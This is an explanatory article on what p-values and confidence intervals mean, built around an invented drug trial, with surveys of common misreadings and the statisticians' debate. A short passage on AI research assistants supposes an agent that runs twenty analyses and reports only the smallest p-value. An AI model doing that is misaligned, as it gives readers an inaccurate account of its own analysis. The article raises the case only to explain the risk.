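# How AI research assistants explain p-values and confidence intervals

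## What a p-value and a confidence interval say

P-values and confidence intervals are among the quantities researchers most often use to report how far chance could have affected a study's result. A medical journal might print that patients on one drug recovered more often than patients on another, followed by "p = 0.011, 95% confidence interval 1.8 to 14.2 percentage points". Statisticians developed these methods in the 1920s and 1930s, and readers have struggled with the results ever since. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including trained statisticians. People now also ask AI research assistants about these numbers. These assistants are systems that explain, summarise, combine or carry out research, and they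 run on large language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of human text. Judging their explanations requires knowing the correct meanings, which a small invented trial can show.

### A trial of two drugs

Suppose researchers randomly assign 500 patients to Drug A and 500 to Drug B. A month later, 260 patients on Drug A have recovered (52%) and 220 on Drug B (44%), a difference of 8 percentage points. Two groups of 500 would almost never recover at exactly the same rate even if everyone took the same drug, because some people recover faster than others and random assignment will put a few more of those people in one group. The researchers want to know whether 8 points is a larger difference than chance usually produces.

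They start by supposing that the two drugs work equally well. This is the *null hypothesis*, the hypothesis under test, usually that there is no difference or no effect. They then work out how much the difference between two such groups varies by chance. The usual measure is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the difference in one trial and the true difference. For two recovery rates it is

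√(0.52 × 0.48 / 500 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 500) ≈ 0.0315,

or 3.15 percentage points. Dividing the observed difference by the standard error gives a number called z, here 8 / 3.15 ≈ 2.54. If the drugs were equally good and the researchers could run the trial over and over, z would follow the bell-shaped normal curve centred on zero. It would land 2.54 or more away from zero, in one direction or the other, about 1.1% of the time. That 0.011 is the p-value.

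Neyman and Pearson pointed out in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) that under the null hypothesis both groups share a single recovery rate, so the best estimate of that rate pools them. Pooling here (480 recoveries among 1,000 patients) raises the standard error from 3.15 to 3.16 points and leaves the p-value at 0.011.

In general, a *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. The definition includes "at least as extreme" because any one exact result, such as 260 recoveries against 220, is improbable under almost any hypothesis. Short definitions often omit the condition about the other assumptions, which *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) emphasizes most. The calculation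 for Drug A assumed that assignment was random, that patients did not drop out for reasons connected with their treatment, and that the researchers had not tried several analyses and reported this one because its p-value was small, which statisticians call p-hacking. A failure of any of these assumptions can produce a p-value of 0.011, as can a real difference between the drugs, and the p-value alone does not show which is responsible.

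Many researchers then compare the p-value with a *significance threshold*, a cut-off, usually 0.05, that they are supposed to fix before they see the data. If the p-value falls below it, they call the result statistically significant, which has little to do with whether the result is important. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance for researchers who are not statisticians, warns that any effect, however tiny, can give a small p-value if the sample is large enough. A difference of half a percentage point between Drug A and Drug B, which few patients would care about, would also give p = 0.011 in a trial with about 128,000 people in each group.

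The researchers can also test differences other than zero. With these data, testing a true difference of 5 points gives a p-value of 0.34, testing 12 points gives 0.20, and testing the observed 8 points gives exactly 1. The values with a p-value above 0.05 form the *95% confidence interval*, which here runs from 1.8 to 14.2 points. The usual shortcut is to take the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 8 ± 6.2. An interval gives more information than a single p-value against zero because it shows that the data fit a modest advantage for Drug A about as well as a large one.

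Now shrink the trial to 200 patients in each group and keep the recovery rates the same.

| | 500 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered on Drug A | 260 (52%) | 104 (52%) |
| Recovered on Drug B | 220 (44%) | 88 (44%) |
| Difference | 8 points | 8 points |
| Standard error | 3.15 points | 4.98 points |
| z | 2.54 | 1.61 |
| p-value | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.8 to 14.2 points | −1.8 to 17.8 points |
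| Power, if the true difference is 8 points | 72% | 36% |

The patients did equally well in the two trials and only the precision differs, yet one result is statistically significant and the other is not. Greenland and colleagues give a similar example in which two trials each find a difference of 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1 and p-values of 0.13 and 0.003. Their direct test of the difference between those trials gives a p-value of 1, because the estimates are identical.

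The smaller trial is also not evidence that the drugs are equal. Its interval includes both no difference and a 16-point advantage, which is twice the advantage observed. Both have a p-value of 0.11, so the data fit them equally well.

The last row of the table gives each trial's *power*, the probability of a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If Drug A truly raises the recovery rate by 8 points, a trial with 200 patients per group will miss significance nearly two times in three. Researchers often plan for a power of 80%, which here would take about 610 patients per group. If the true difference were 4 points, all of these trials would have much less power.

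### Why 0.011 is not the chance that Drug A is useless

A p-value of 0.011 means that if Drug A and Drug B were equally effective, data at least as extreme as those observed would arise 1.1% of the time. A doctor wants to know the reverse, which is how likely the drugs are to be equal given these data. It is easy to confuse the two and read p = 0.011 as a 1.1% chance that Drug A is no better than Drug B. This mistake is called the inverse probability fallacy.

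A p-value can be very different from the probability that the two drugs are equal. Suppose a factory mix-up puts the same pill in both bottles. About one trial in ninety will still produce a p-value of 0.011 or less, even though the probability that the drugs are equal is 100%.

To answer the doctor's question from a p-value, somebody has to estimate how often drugs of this sort work. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun (2014) gives an example in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 candidate drugs, one hypothesis each, and that 100 of the drugs work. With 80% power, the researchers detect 80 of the 100. With a threshold of 0.05, they also get significant results for 5% of the 900 useless drugs, which is 45. Of the 125 significant results, 45, or 36%, are false, even though nobody cheated and every assumption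 of the tests holds.

Colquhoun introduces the calculation through medical screening, where the same arithmetic may be more familiar. In the example, a test for mild cognitive impairment detects 80% of the people who have it and correctly clears 95% of those who don't. If 1% of the population has the condition and 10,000 people take the test, it gives 80 true positives and 495 false positives, so 86% of the positives are false. The share is this high because the 5% error rate applies to the 9,900 people without the condition, who far outnumber the 100 who have it.

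The 36% depends on how many of the drugs work and on the power of the tests. If half of the 1,000 drugs work, only about 6% of the significant results are false. If one in ten works but the power is 50%, which Colquhoun regards as common in published research, the false share rises to 47%. A 2015 reply, *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objects that Colquhoun simply assumed scientists' hypotheses are right about 10% of the time, and calculates that the share of false positives falls to 5% once they are right at least 55% of the time. That is a fair complaint about the headline figure, and Colquhoun himself says that nobody usually knows the true fraction. But the objection also illustrates his main point, that the chance a significant result is false depends on the fraction of tested hypotheses that are true, which neither the data nor the p-value provides.

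The 1,000-drug calculation understates the risk of a false positive for results close to the threshold, because it counts a p-value of 0.049 the same as one of 0.0001. In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2017) considered a single result of exactly 0.05 and found that it favours a real effect by odds of only about 3 to 1. To keep the risk of a false positive to 5% at that p-value, a researcher would have to be 87% sure of the effect before running the experiment. If only one such hypothesis in ten is true, even p = 0.001 leaves a risk of 8%. Statisticians disagree about whether p-values should be judged by this risk, and some would supplement p-values with other measures or replace them.

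### What the 95% refers to

Most people who see a confidence interval make the same mistake. They take "95% confidence interval 1.8 to 14.2" to mean that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between 1.8 and 14.2. In 1937 Jerzy Neyman, who developed the method, imagined a statistician who has drawn a sample and calculated limits of 1 and 2 with a 99% procedure. He asked whether the probability that the true value lies between 1 and 2 is 99%, and wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

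He reasons that the true value is fixed, though unknown, so the probability that it lies between 1 and 2 is either one or zero. Before the trial, however, the limits are still uncertain because they depend on which patients end up in which group, so it makes sense to ask how often limits calculated this way will enclose the true value. The 95% is that frequency, which statisticians call the *coverage* of the method.

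A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges include the true value in 95% of repeated studies when the method's assumptions hold. Suppose Drug A's true advantage is 5 points and 100 teams each run the trial with 500 patients per group. Each team gets its own interval, about 12 points wide, and chance shifts where it falls. Roughly 95 of the 100 intervals will include 5, as the interval from 1.8 to 14.2 does. If the true advantage were 1 point, that same interval would miss it, and the team that calculated it would have no way of telling.

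Neyman pointed out that the long-run share of correct intervals would be the same if a statistician dealt with a thousand different problems over a career, each with a different unknown quantity, instead of repeating one study. He compared the statistician to the owner of a gambling bank, who knows how often the bank will win over many games. That knowledge does not help the owner guess how the gamblers have bet once the roulette ball has stopped at a particular number.

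Reading a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value may do little harm for an ordinary trial with no other information, but it is wrong in the factory mix-up. If both bottles hold the same pill, the true difference is zero, and an interval from 1.8 to 14.2 has no chance of containing it, although the method that produced the interval still has 95% coverage. Other outside knowledge about the drugs causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Greenland and colleagues explain that to calculate a range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, the analyst must add an assumption about which effect sizes were plausible beforehand, called a prior distribution. The result is a Bayesian credible interval, which rests on more assumptions than a confidence interval.

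If a second team repeats a trial at the same size, the chance that its estimate falls inside the first team's 95% confidence interval is about 83%, not 95%, because both estimates vary randomly.

### Two theories in one textbook recipe

Some of the confusion goes back to a dispute among statisticians. Ronald Fisher, who did the most to spread the p-value, treated it as a measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis in the experiment at hand. In 1935 he called 5% a usual and convenient standard, but by 1956 he had changed his mind. *Mindless statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004) quotes him as saying that no scientist rejects hypotheses at one fixed level year after year. Fisher wanted researchers to publish the exact p-value without declaring a hypothesis accepted or rejected.

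Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could give valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep mistakes rare in the long run. The researcher names an alternative as well as the null hypothesis and decides in advance how often to tolerate rejecting a true hypothesis and how often to tolerate accepting a false one. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on whether it is worse to punish the innocent or to free the guilty. Gigerenzer's example is a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. Each day she measures a sample, and she stops production if the average diameter falls in the rejection region. She need not believe that anything is wrong that day, because she is following a policy whose error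 rates she chose beforehand.

The difference between p-values of 0.04 and 0.0001 matters in Fisher's scheme but not in this one, as long as both are below the threshold.

According to Gigerenzer, from the 1950s onwards textbook writers in psychology and neighbouring fields merged Fisher's procedure with Neyman and Pearson's, mostly without saying that the two had been separate. Students learned to set up a single null hypothesis, as Fisher did, and then to make a yes-or-no decision, as Neyman and Pearson did, at a 5% level adopted without thought. Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, compares the procedures and finds that the merged version uses the p-value as both evidence and an error rate. This leads researchers to write that Drug A beats Drug B "with a 1.1% chance of error". In Fisher's approach 0.011 is not an error rate, and in Neyman and Pearson's the error rate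 is the 5% fixed before the trial, which applies to the long run of tests in which the null hypothesis is true.

*The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025), a post on Replication Index, a blog about psychological research, disputes this history. It argues that the textbook procedure is "pure Fisher" and that psychologists never adopted Neyman and Pearson's framework. Planning a trial for 80% power is hard to reconcile with that claim, since Fisher's method doesn't use power. But Gigerenzer concedes that textbooks that teach power tend to leave it out of their examples. The dispute is mostly about whom to blame. Either way, readers find an exact p-value printed next to a yes-or-no verdict, often with no explanation of how the two relate.

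### Where an AI research assistant meets these numbers

In the simplest case, a user asks whether p = 0.011 means there is a 1.1% chance that Drug A is useless. An assistant that knows the definition of a p-value can answer no.

Interpreting a result is harder for an assistant than defining a p-value, because the question doesn't mention the definition. If a user shows it the trial with 200 patients per group and asks which patients recovered more often, the assistant should answer that those on Drug A did, 52% against 44%. The p-value of 0.11 is relevant to what to expect of future patients. When the assistant summarises a paper, it also has to decide what to leave out. If it omits the confidence interval from −1.8 to 17.8 percentage points, "no significant difference" can easily become "no difference".

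A user may also ask what the research on Drug A shows, which requires the assistant to combine sources. Given both trials, it could report one positive and one negative study, even though the two found exactly the same thing.

Finally, some assistants work as AI agents, systems that take many steps by themselves, and run the analysis from the raw patient records. The agent then chooses the outcome, the exclusions and the test, so interpreting the p-value means assuming that the agent did not pick the analysis because its p-value was small. A reader who sees only "p = 0.011" cannot tell whether the agent ran one analysis or ran twenty and reported the one with the smallest p-value.

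## How researchers, clinicians and students misread them

The psychologists Rosenthal and Gaito published the first test of how people read p-values in 1963. They asked 19 psychology researchers and graduate students how strongly they would believe results with 14 different p-values, and belief rose as the p-value fell. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed this line of research up to 2024, choosing 55 studies from 6,300 references. The participants included students, doctors, pharmacists, published researchers, statisticians and statistics teachers. The studies asked different kinds of people different questions, so Lytsy and colleagues did not calculate an average error rate, and the figures below come from individual studies. Many of the surveys had low or unknown response rates. People who answer a survey about statistics probably know more about the subject than people who don't, so Lytsy and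 colleagues suspect that misreadings are even more common than the surveys suggest.

Much of this research reuses three short questionnaires. Oakes published one on p-values and significance in 1986, Falk and Greenbaum published another in 1995, and Hoekstra and colleagues published one on confidence intervals in 2014.

### Six statements about a p-value

Michael Oakes gave 70 British academic psychologists a story about a treatment that might change performance on some task. In the story, a researcher compares 20 treated people with 20 untreated people. A t-test, which compares two averages much as the z calculation compared two recovery rates, gives p = 0.01. The psychologists marked six statements, all of them false, as true or false, where "false" meant that the statement does not follow from the result.

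Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, gave the same statements to psychology students and their teachers at six German universities and told them that several or none might be correct. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) compares the British and German answers. Here are the percentages, with the statements reworded to fit the trial that gave 500 patients Drug A and 500 Drug B and found p = 0.011.

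| Statement | Misreading | British psychologists who marked it true | German students | German lecturers not teaching statistics | German statistics teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have disproved that the drugs are equal | Fallacy of proof | 1% | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| We have found the probability that the drugs are equal | Inverse probability fallacy | 36% | 32% | 26% | 17% |
| We have proved that the drugs differ | Fallacy of proof | 6% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
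| We can work out the probability that the drugs differ | Inverse probability fallacy | 66% | 59% | 33% | 33% |
| If we decide that the drugs differ, we know the chance that we are wrong | Error probability fallacy | 86% | 68% | 67% | 73% |
| If we repeated the trial many times, 98.9% of the repeats would be significant | Replication fallacy | 60% | 41% | 49% | 37% |

None of the 44 German students rejected all six statements, although all had passed a course covering significance testing. Among the lecturers and professors, 4 of the 39 who did not teach statistics rejected all six, as did 6 of the 30 who taught it.

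Relatively few people accepted the two statements about proof, which are false because, as in the factory mix-up, two identical drugs can still produce a small p-value. Many more accepted the statement about the chance of being wrong, which sounds technical and careful. But a researcher who decides that the drugs differ is wrong only if the drugs are equal, so the chance of being wrong is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Gigerenzer and colleagues point this out and report that 17% of the statistics teachers accepted the claim when it was worded as a statement about the null hypothesis, while 73% accepted it when it was worded as a statement about a wrong decision.

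The replication fallacy is the belief that 1 minus the p-value is the chance that a repeat of the study will be significant. That chance is the power of the repeat, which depends on the true difference between the drugs. If Drug A's true advantage is 8 points, 72% of repeats with 500 patients per group will be significant. If it is 4 points, only about a quarter will be. The researchers cannot tell from the p-value which of these is closer to the truth.

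Falk and Greenbaum described a significant result to 53 Israeli psychology students and asked them to choose among five answers: "we proved" that the null hypothesis is false, "we proved" that the alternative is true, "we showed" that the null hypothesis is improbable, "we showed" that the alternative is probable, or none of these. Only 13% correctly chose "none of these", even though the students had read an article warning against the other conclusions.

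The word "improbable" makes the error harder to see. If only 1% of candidate drugs work, most significant results come from useless drugs, just as most positive screening tests came from people without the condition. So the null hypothesis can still be probable after a significant result.

In one of the larger surveys since run in China, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Psychology*, tested 1,479 people from many fields, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. They found that 89% made at least one error about p-values, and most were confident in their wrong answers. Times Higher Education reported that the error rate was 85 to 90% even in mathematics and statistics. In an earlier Swedish survey, Lytsy and two colleagues asked only whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability that a hypothesis is true. Only 10.7% of medical doctoral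 students and 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists answered both questions correctly.

These readers may have learned the errors from textbooks and journals, the kind of text language models also learn from. Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the inverse probability fallacy to the first textbooks that taught significance testing to psychologists. In one of them, published in 1942, Guilford wrote that if a test comes out one way, "the hypothesis is probably correct". In 1962 the editor of a leading psychology journal wrote that the significance level measures confidence that a result would repeat. In 2006 Hoekstra and colleagues checked a sample of psychology articles and found that more than half treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect.

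### Significant, large and important

Oakes's list leaves out several misreadings that matter to patients. One is the clinical or practical significance fallacy, the assumption that a statistically significant result is an important one. The half-point difference in the trial with 128,000 people per group was statistically significant but too small to matter to most patients. About a third of 707 American pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance, and 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed with a slightly different wording of that claim.

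People also take a small p-value as a sign of a large effect, a mistake called the effect size fallacy. In the trials of Drug A, the half-point difference and the 8-point difference have the same p-value because the trial that found the half-point difference was far larger. Kühberger and colleagues told Austrian psychology students only whether a result was significant and asked them to guess the size of the effect. The students guessed large effects for significant results and negligible effects for nonsignificant ones.

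The reverse mistake, the *no-effect error*, is to read a non-significant result as evidence that there is no effect. A reader who makes it would conclude from the trial with 200 patients per group, where p = 0.11, that Drug A and Drug B are equally good. The reader may then decide that this trial disagrees with the larger one because only the larger one found a difference, although both found the same 8 points. Lytsy and colleagues call this the difference-in-significance fallacy. McShane and Gal varied the p-value attached to the same data and found that even researchers with statistical training fall into this kind of all-or-nothing reading.

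### Misreading the interval

Many reformers have hoped that confidence intervals would prevent these errors. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) tested whether people understand the intervals themselves. They described a Professor Bumbledorf whose experiment gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for the mean. They asked psychology students and researchers at Dutch universities to judge six statements, all of which Hoekstra and colleagues considered false.

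| Statement | First-year students (442) who marked it true | Master's students (34) | Researchers (118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is above 0 with a probability of at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The true mean is 0 with a probability below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The null hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
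| We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repeated experiments, the true mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

Eleven of the 594 people, about 2%, rejected all six statements. The first-year students had never taken a class on statistical inference, yet they accepted about as many statements on average (3.51) as the researchers did (3.45). Researchers who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

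The fourth statement is the probability fallacy, the mistake of giving one finished interval a 95% chance of containing the true value. The last statement is wrong because the true difference stays the same when a trial is repeated, while the intervals vary. If 100 teams repeat the Drug A trial, the true difference is between 1.8 and 14.2 points in all 100 repeats or in none of them.

Some readers mistake the interval for a range of individual results, as if 95% of patients gained between 1.8 and 14.2 points from Drug A. A single patient cannot gain points, because each one either recovers or does not. Fidler (2005) found that Australian students often confused a confidence interval with the spread of the scores, or with a range for the sample average.

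Cumming and colleagues found that many published researchers expect about 95% of the means from repeat studies to fall inside the first study's 95% interval, when the true figure is about 83.4%. To derive this figure, suppose two trials of the same size have the same standard error, SE, and give estimates d₁ and d₂. The first interval runs from d₁ − 1.96 × SE to d₁ + 1.96 × SE, so it includes d₂ whenever the two estimates are less than 1.96 × SE apart.

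Both estimates vary around the true difference, and neither affects the other, so their variances add. The gap between them therefore has a standard deviation of

√(SE² + SE²) = √2 × SE,

which is larger than the standard error of either trial alone. Measured in these units, the interval reaches only

1.96 × SE / (√2 × SE) = 1.96 / √2 ≈ 1.386

on each side. A normal curve has 83.4% of its area within 1.386 standard deviations of its centre. The standard error cancels out, so the answer is the same for 500 patients per group as for 200.

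For Drug A, the difference between the estimates from two trials of 500 per group has a standard deviation of 4.45 points. A range that would include 95% of later estimates is therefore wider than the confidence interval. It is 8 ± 8.7 points, or −0.7 to 16.7, so a repeat could find no advantage for Drug A.

The 83.4% is an average over many first trials. The interval from 1.8 to 14.2 will contain 95% of later estimates if Drug A's true advantage is exactly 8 points, but only about 40% if the true advantage is 1 point.

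Readers also make mistakes when they compare two intervals by eye. In the Drug A trial, the 95% interval for the recovery rate is 47.6% to 56.4% on Drug A and 39.6% to 48.4% on Drug B. Because the intervals overlap, many people would conclude that the drugs do not differ significantly, although p = 0.011. The difference can be significant despite the overlap because chance rarely pushes one group to the bottom of its range and the other to the top in the same trial. Belia and colleagues found errors of this kind among 473 published researchers. Lytsy and colleagues describe the reverse as a misconception, namely the belief that intervals which do not overlap indicate significance. For two independent groups like these, that belief is correct.

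### How good the questionnaires are

Oakes's story gives the t-test 18 degrees of freedom, the number that determines which curve the p-value comes from, but two groups of 20 people give 38. This hardly matters, because the stated t of 2.7 gives a p-value of about 0.015 with 18 degrees of freedom and 0.010 with 38, and the six statements are false either way. Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018), in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, corrected the number before they tested 362 Chinese students and researchers. Even so, 99% made at least one error on the p-value statements, and 93% made at least one on Hoekstra's interval statements.

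A more serious problem is that every statement is false and the participants had to answer them all. Someone who guessed at random on Hoekstra's six statements would accept three on average and reject all six 1.6% of the time. The first-year students' results look much like that. So the famous 2% is roughly what guessing produces, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish people who hold a wrong belief from people who have no belief. Either would be worrying in researchers who publish intervals. The German statistics teachers did much better than chance on Oakes's statements, with 20% rejecting all six, so some of them clearly knew the material.

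García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, raise this complaint and a deeper one. They deny that the statement about being "95% confident" is plainly false. They compare a study to drawing a ball from an urn in which 95% of the balls are red. Each study draws one claim of the form "the true mean lies between these limits" from a population of such claims, 95% of which are true, but nobody learns whether the drawn claim is true. On this view, a reader who says "95% confident" may be correctly describing the claim rather than attaching a probability to the location of the mean.

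They repeated the survey in Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students and added two statements that they considered correct. The first was that the claim that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 0.95 probability of being true, and the second was that the data are compatible with that range. They then asked the master's students which answers they would rather have left blank. Of the 144 who replied, 18 would have left every answer blank and only 15 stood by all their answers.

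García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana conclude from a statistical model of the answers that master's students leaned towards the correct statements. But when the statements are compared individually, the correct ones were not noticeably more popular than the others, even without the answers that students would have skipped. The survey shows that many answers were guesses. It gives much weaker evidence that students accepted Hoekstra's statements because they understood them in a correct sense.

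Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, answer a similar objection from Miller and Ulrich. They accept that the alternative readings are correct but call them trivial restatements of the definition that give the reader no information about where the true value is. They also raise the reference class problem, that one interval belongs to many populations. Among all 95% intervals, 95% include the true value. Among intervals from trials where both bottles hold the same pill and the result is significant, none does, because the true difference is zero and a significant result means the interval excludes zero. The 95% figure applies to Drug A's interval only if the reader chooses to count it in the first population.

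Lytsy and colleagues agree with Morey and reject the added statement about a probability of 0.95. The phrase "95% confident" is still hard to score, because textbooks use it and a reader may mean only the definition. Dropping it would change little, since the researchers in Hoekstra's survey would still have accepted an average of about 2.9 of the other five statements. Of these researchers, 58% accepted the statement in which the true mean moves from one experiment to the next, which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also consider wrong.

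Some test-writers have made these errors themselves. Lytsy and colleagues found a Saudi survey in which none of the three definitions of a p-value was correct. Two surveys of academic psychologists counted it as true that p = 0.001 allows the conclusion that differences "are not due to chance". A Greek survey of medical residents gave credit for saying there is a "95% likelihood" that the true relative risk lies within the interval. Anyone who reuses these answer keys will mark some correct answers wrong.

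Lytsy and colleagues also excluded studies of laypeople from their review. The closest group it covers is probably Hoekstra's first-year students, who had not studied statistical inference. But they were university students answering questions about an abstract example, so their answers are a poor guide to how a patient would read "p = 0.011" in an article about a drug. Articles written for the public can also contain these errors. *Missförstånd om statistik vanliga även bland erfarna forskare* ("Misunderstandings about statistics common even among experienced researchers"; Gudmundsson, 2026), which reported the review to Swedish readers, explains statistical significance in passing as meaning that a result is real and not due to chance.

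### Whether intervals and effect sizes help

Fidler gave Australian students non-significant results. When the results were reported with p-values, 39% of the students read them as showing no effect, compared with 13% when they were reported with confidence intervals. That is a large improvement, but it seems to depend on how readers use the interval. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 109 internal medicine physicians at McMaster University in Canada in early 2025 for *Crossing the null does not mean “no effect”*. When the estimate showed a benefit or harm and the interval excluded zero effect, 81 to 98% of the physicians recognised an effect, but only 13 to 18% did when the interval included zero effect.

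The scoring is open to dispute. Agarwal and colleagues counted the best estimate as the right answer, so for the smaller Drug A trial, with its interval from −1.8 to 17.8 points, physicians had to say that Drug A works better to be marked correct. A cautious physician might reasonably say that the trial was inconclusive. But most of the physicians went further and used the interval as a significance test, concluding that there was no effect.

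Coulson and colleagues asked 330 published authors to compare two studies with similar results, only one of them significant. Among respondents who saw confidence intervals, 95% of those who didn't mention significance correctly called the results similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. Respondents chose how to read the intervals, so part of the gap may come from better-informed people ignoring significance.

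Lyu, Peng and Hu translated Coulson's example and randomly assigned 246 people to see it with p-values or with intervals. In the example, one study of an insomnia treatment found an improvement of 3.61 (p = 0.02) and another found 2.23 (p = 0.22). A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of roughly 0.6, so the two results are consistent. Only about a third of the people who saw intervals agreed that the studies were broadly consistent, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who saw p-values.

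Confidence intervals can also lead readers back to the all-or-nothing judgments they were meant to prevent. When Hoekstra and colleagues tested 66 doctoral students in 2012, the students made fewer errors with intervals than with p-values, but with intervals their confidence more often dropped sharply at the significance threshold.

Another common recommendation is to report how large the effect is. In *Not a panacea*, Eisenhut, Wiemann and colleagues (2026) tested this with 121 medical students. Each student read three invented abstracts. One gave only the sample size and p-value, one added the averages and standard deviations, and one also gave Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. The students judged six false statements about each abstract.

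The extra numbers reduced errors in only one of the three medical topics, a cholesterol drug tested on 15,000 people, with p < 0.001 and a tiny effect (d = 0.12). On that topic, 88% of students who saw only the p-value inferred that the difference was clinically relevant, compared with 61% of those who also saw the extra numbers. Students who saw all the numbers still accepted two of the six false statements on average.

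That one success is flawed because Eisenhut and colleagues accidentally swapped the two averages, so the abstract described a drug that lowers cholesterol while the average it reported was slightly higher in the treated patients. A student who noticed would have had good reason to doubt the benefit even without understanding p-values. The swap cannot explain the whole drop in errors, because errors also fell between the version with averages and the version with Cohen's d, and both contained the swap. No student mentioned the contradiction, although all of them could leave comments.

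Students also rated the size of each effect from "no effect" to "very large effect". They gave the cholesterol drug the highest average rating, just above a study of 20 people with a much larger effect (d = 1.00, p = 0.04). Students in their seventh semester or later, when the German curriculum expects a more advanced grasp of significance, did only slightly better than those in earlier semesters, accepting an average of 6.7 false statements out of 19 compared with 7.3.

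## What statisticians advise and where they disagree

Printing intervals and effect sizes has helped readers only some of the time, so statisticians have argued for larger changes, such as new words, new thresholds, new methods, or a ban on the old ones. The modern round of this argument began in February 2014, when George Cobb, an emeritus professor at Mount Holyoke College, asked a forum of the American Statistical Association why so many colleges teach p = 0.05. He answered that scientists and journal editors use it, and that they use it because they were taught it in college. The Association had never taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice, but its board decided to take one on this.

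### The 2016 statement

The board of the American Statistical Association invited more than two dozen experts with opposing views, and 20 of them met for two days in October 2015. Wasserstein and Lazar report that the group easily found points of agreement and just as easily found points of intense disagreement. Members argued at length over a sentence calling a p-value near 0.05 only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, but kept it. Some disliked the decision to leave out power and alternative hypotheses for simplicity. The Association published six principles in March 2016, and researchers have since put them into language models' prompts.

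1. A p-value can indicate how badly the data fit a specified statistical model. For Drug A, the model is that the drugs are equal and that every other assumption of the trial holds.
2. A p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data.
3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
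4. Researchers must report fully, including how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.
5. A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect.
6. By itself, a p-value is not a good measure of the evidence about a hypothesis.

The second principle covers a mistake that people often make when correcting someone else. They say that p = 0.011 is not the probability that the drugs are equal, but the probability that chance alone produced the difference. Greenland (2026) points out in the lecture slides *Meta-statistics* that the two claims are logically identical, because "chance alone produced the difference" is the null hypothesis.

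Wasserstein and Lazar wrote that nothing in the statement was new. Matthews, a statistician and former journalist who later assessed it for its tenth anniversary (Matthews, 2026), complained in 2017 that it focused on what researchers should not do. Several groups soon proposed what researchers should do, but their proposals conflict.

### Retiring the phrase

In 2019, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane called in *Nature* for scientists to retire statistical significance. More than 800 people signed the call, according to *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors. The signatories objected to what Greenland calls *dichotomania*, treating results on either side of a significance threshold as different in kind. An editorial by Wasserstein, Lazar and a colleague went as far the same year, advising researchers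 about the phrase "statistically significant": "don't say it and don't use it".

In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) recommend that researchers stop using significance thresholds as the default way to decide what counts as a discovery, but they say they do not want to ban p-values.

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis replied that science needs a filter to avoid drowning in noise, and warned of "statistical anarchy". Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019) answered in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical* that the filter itself adds noise. They argue that looking only at significant results exaggerates effects. Suppose Drug A's true advantage is 4 points and many teams run the trial with 200 patients per group. A team gets a significant result in Drug A's favour only if it observes an advantage of at least 9.8 points, so a reader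 who sees only those results will think the advantage is more than twice its true size. They also argue that p-values vary too much between repeated trials to be a reliable filter. If the true advantage is 8 points and teams repeat the trial with 500 patients per group, only eight in ten of them will get a p-value between 0.0001 and 0.2.

Greenland gives a published example of the harm. In 2016, researchers studying statins and glioma, a brain cancer, estimated an odds ratio of 0.75, meaning lower odds of the cancer among heavy statin users, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 1.17. They wrote that this did not support earlier reports of a protective association. But the earlier estimates were 0.72 and 0.76, so the results clearly agree. Combining all three gives 0.75 with p = 0.0016, which may reflect a benefit or a shared bias.

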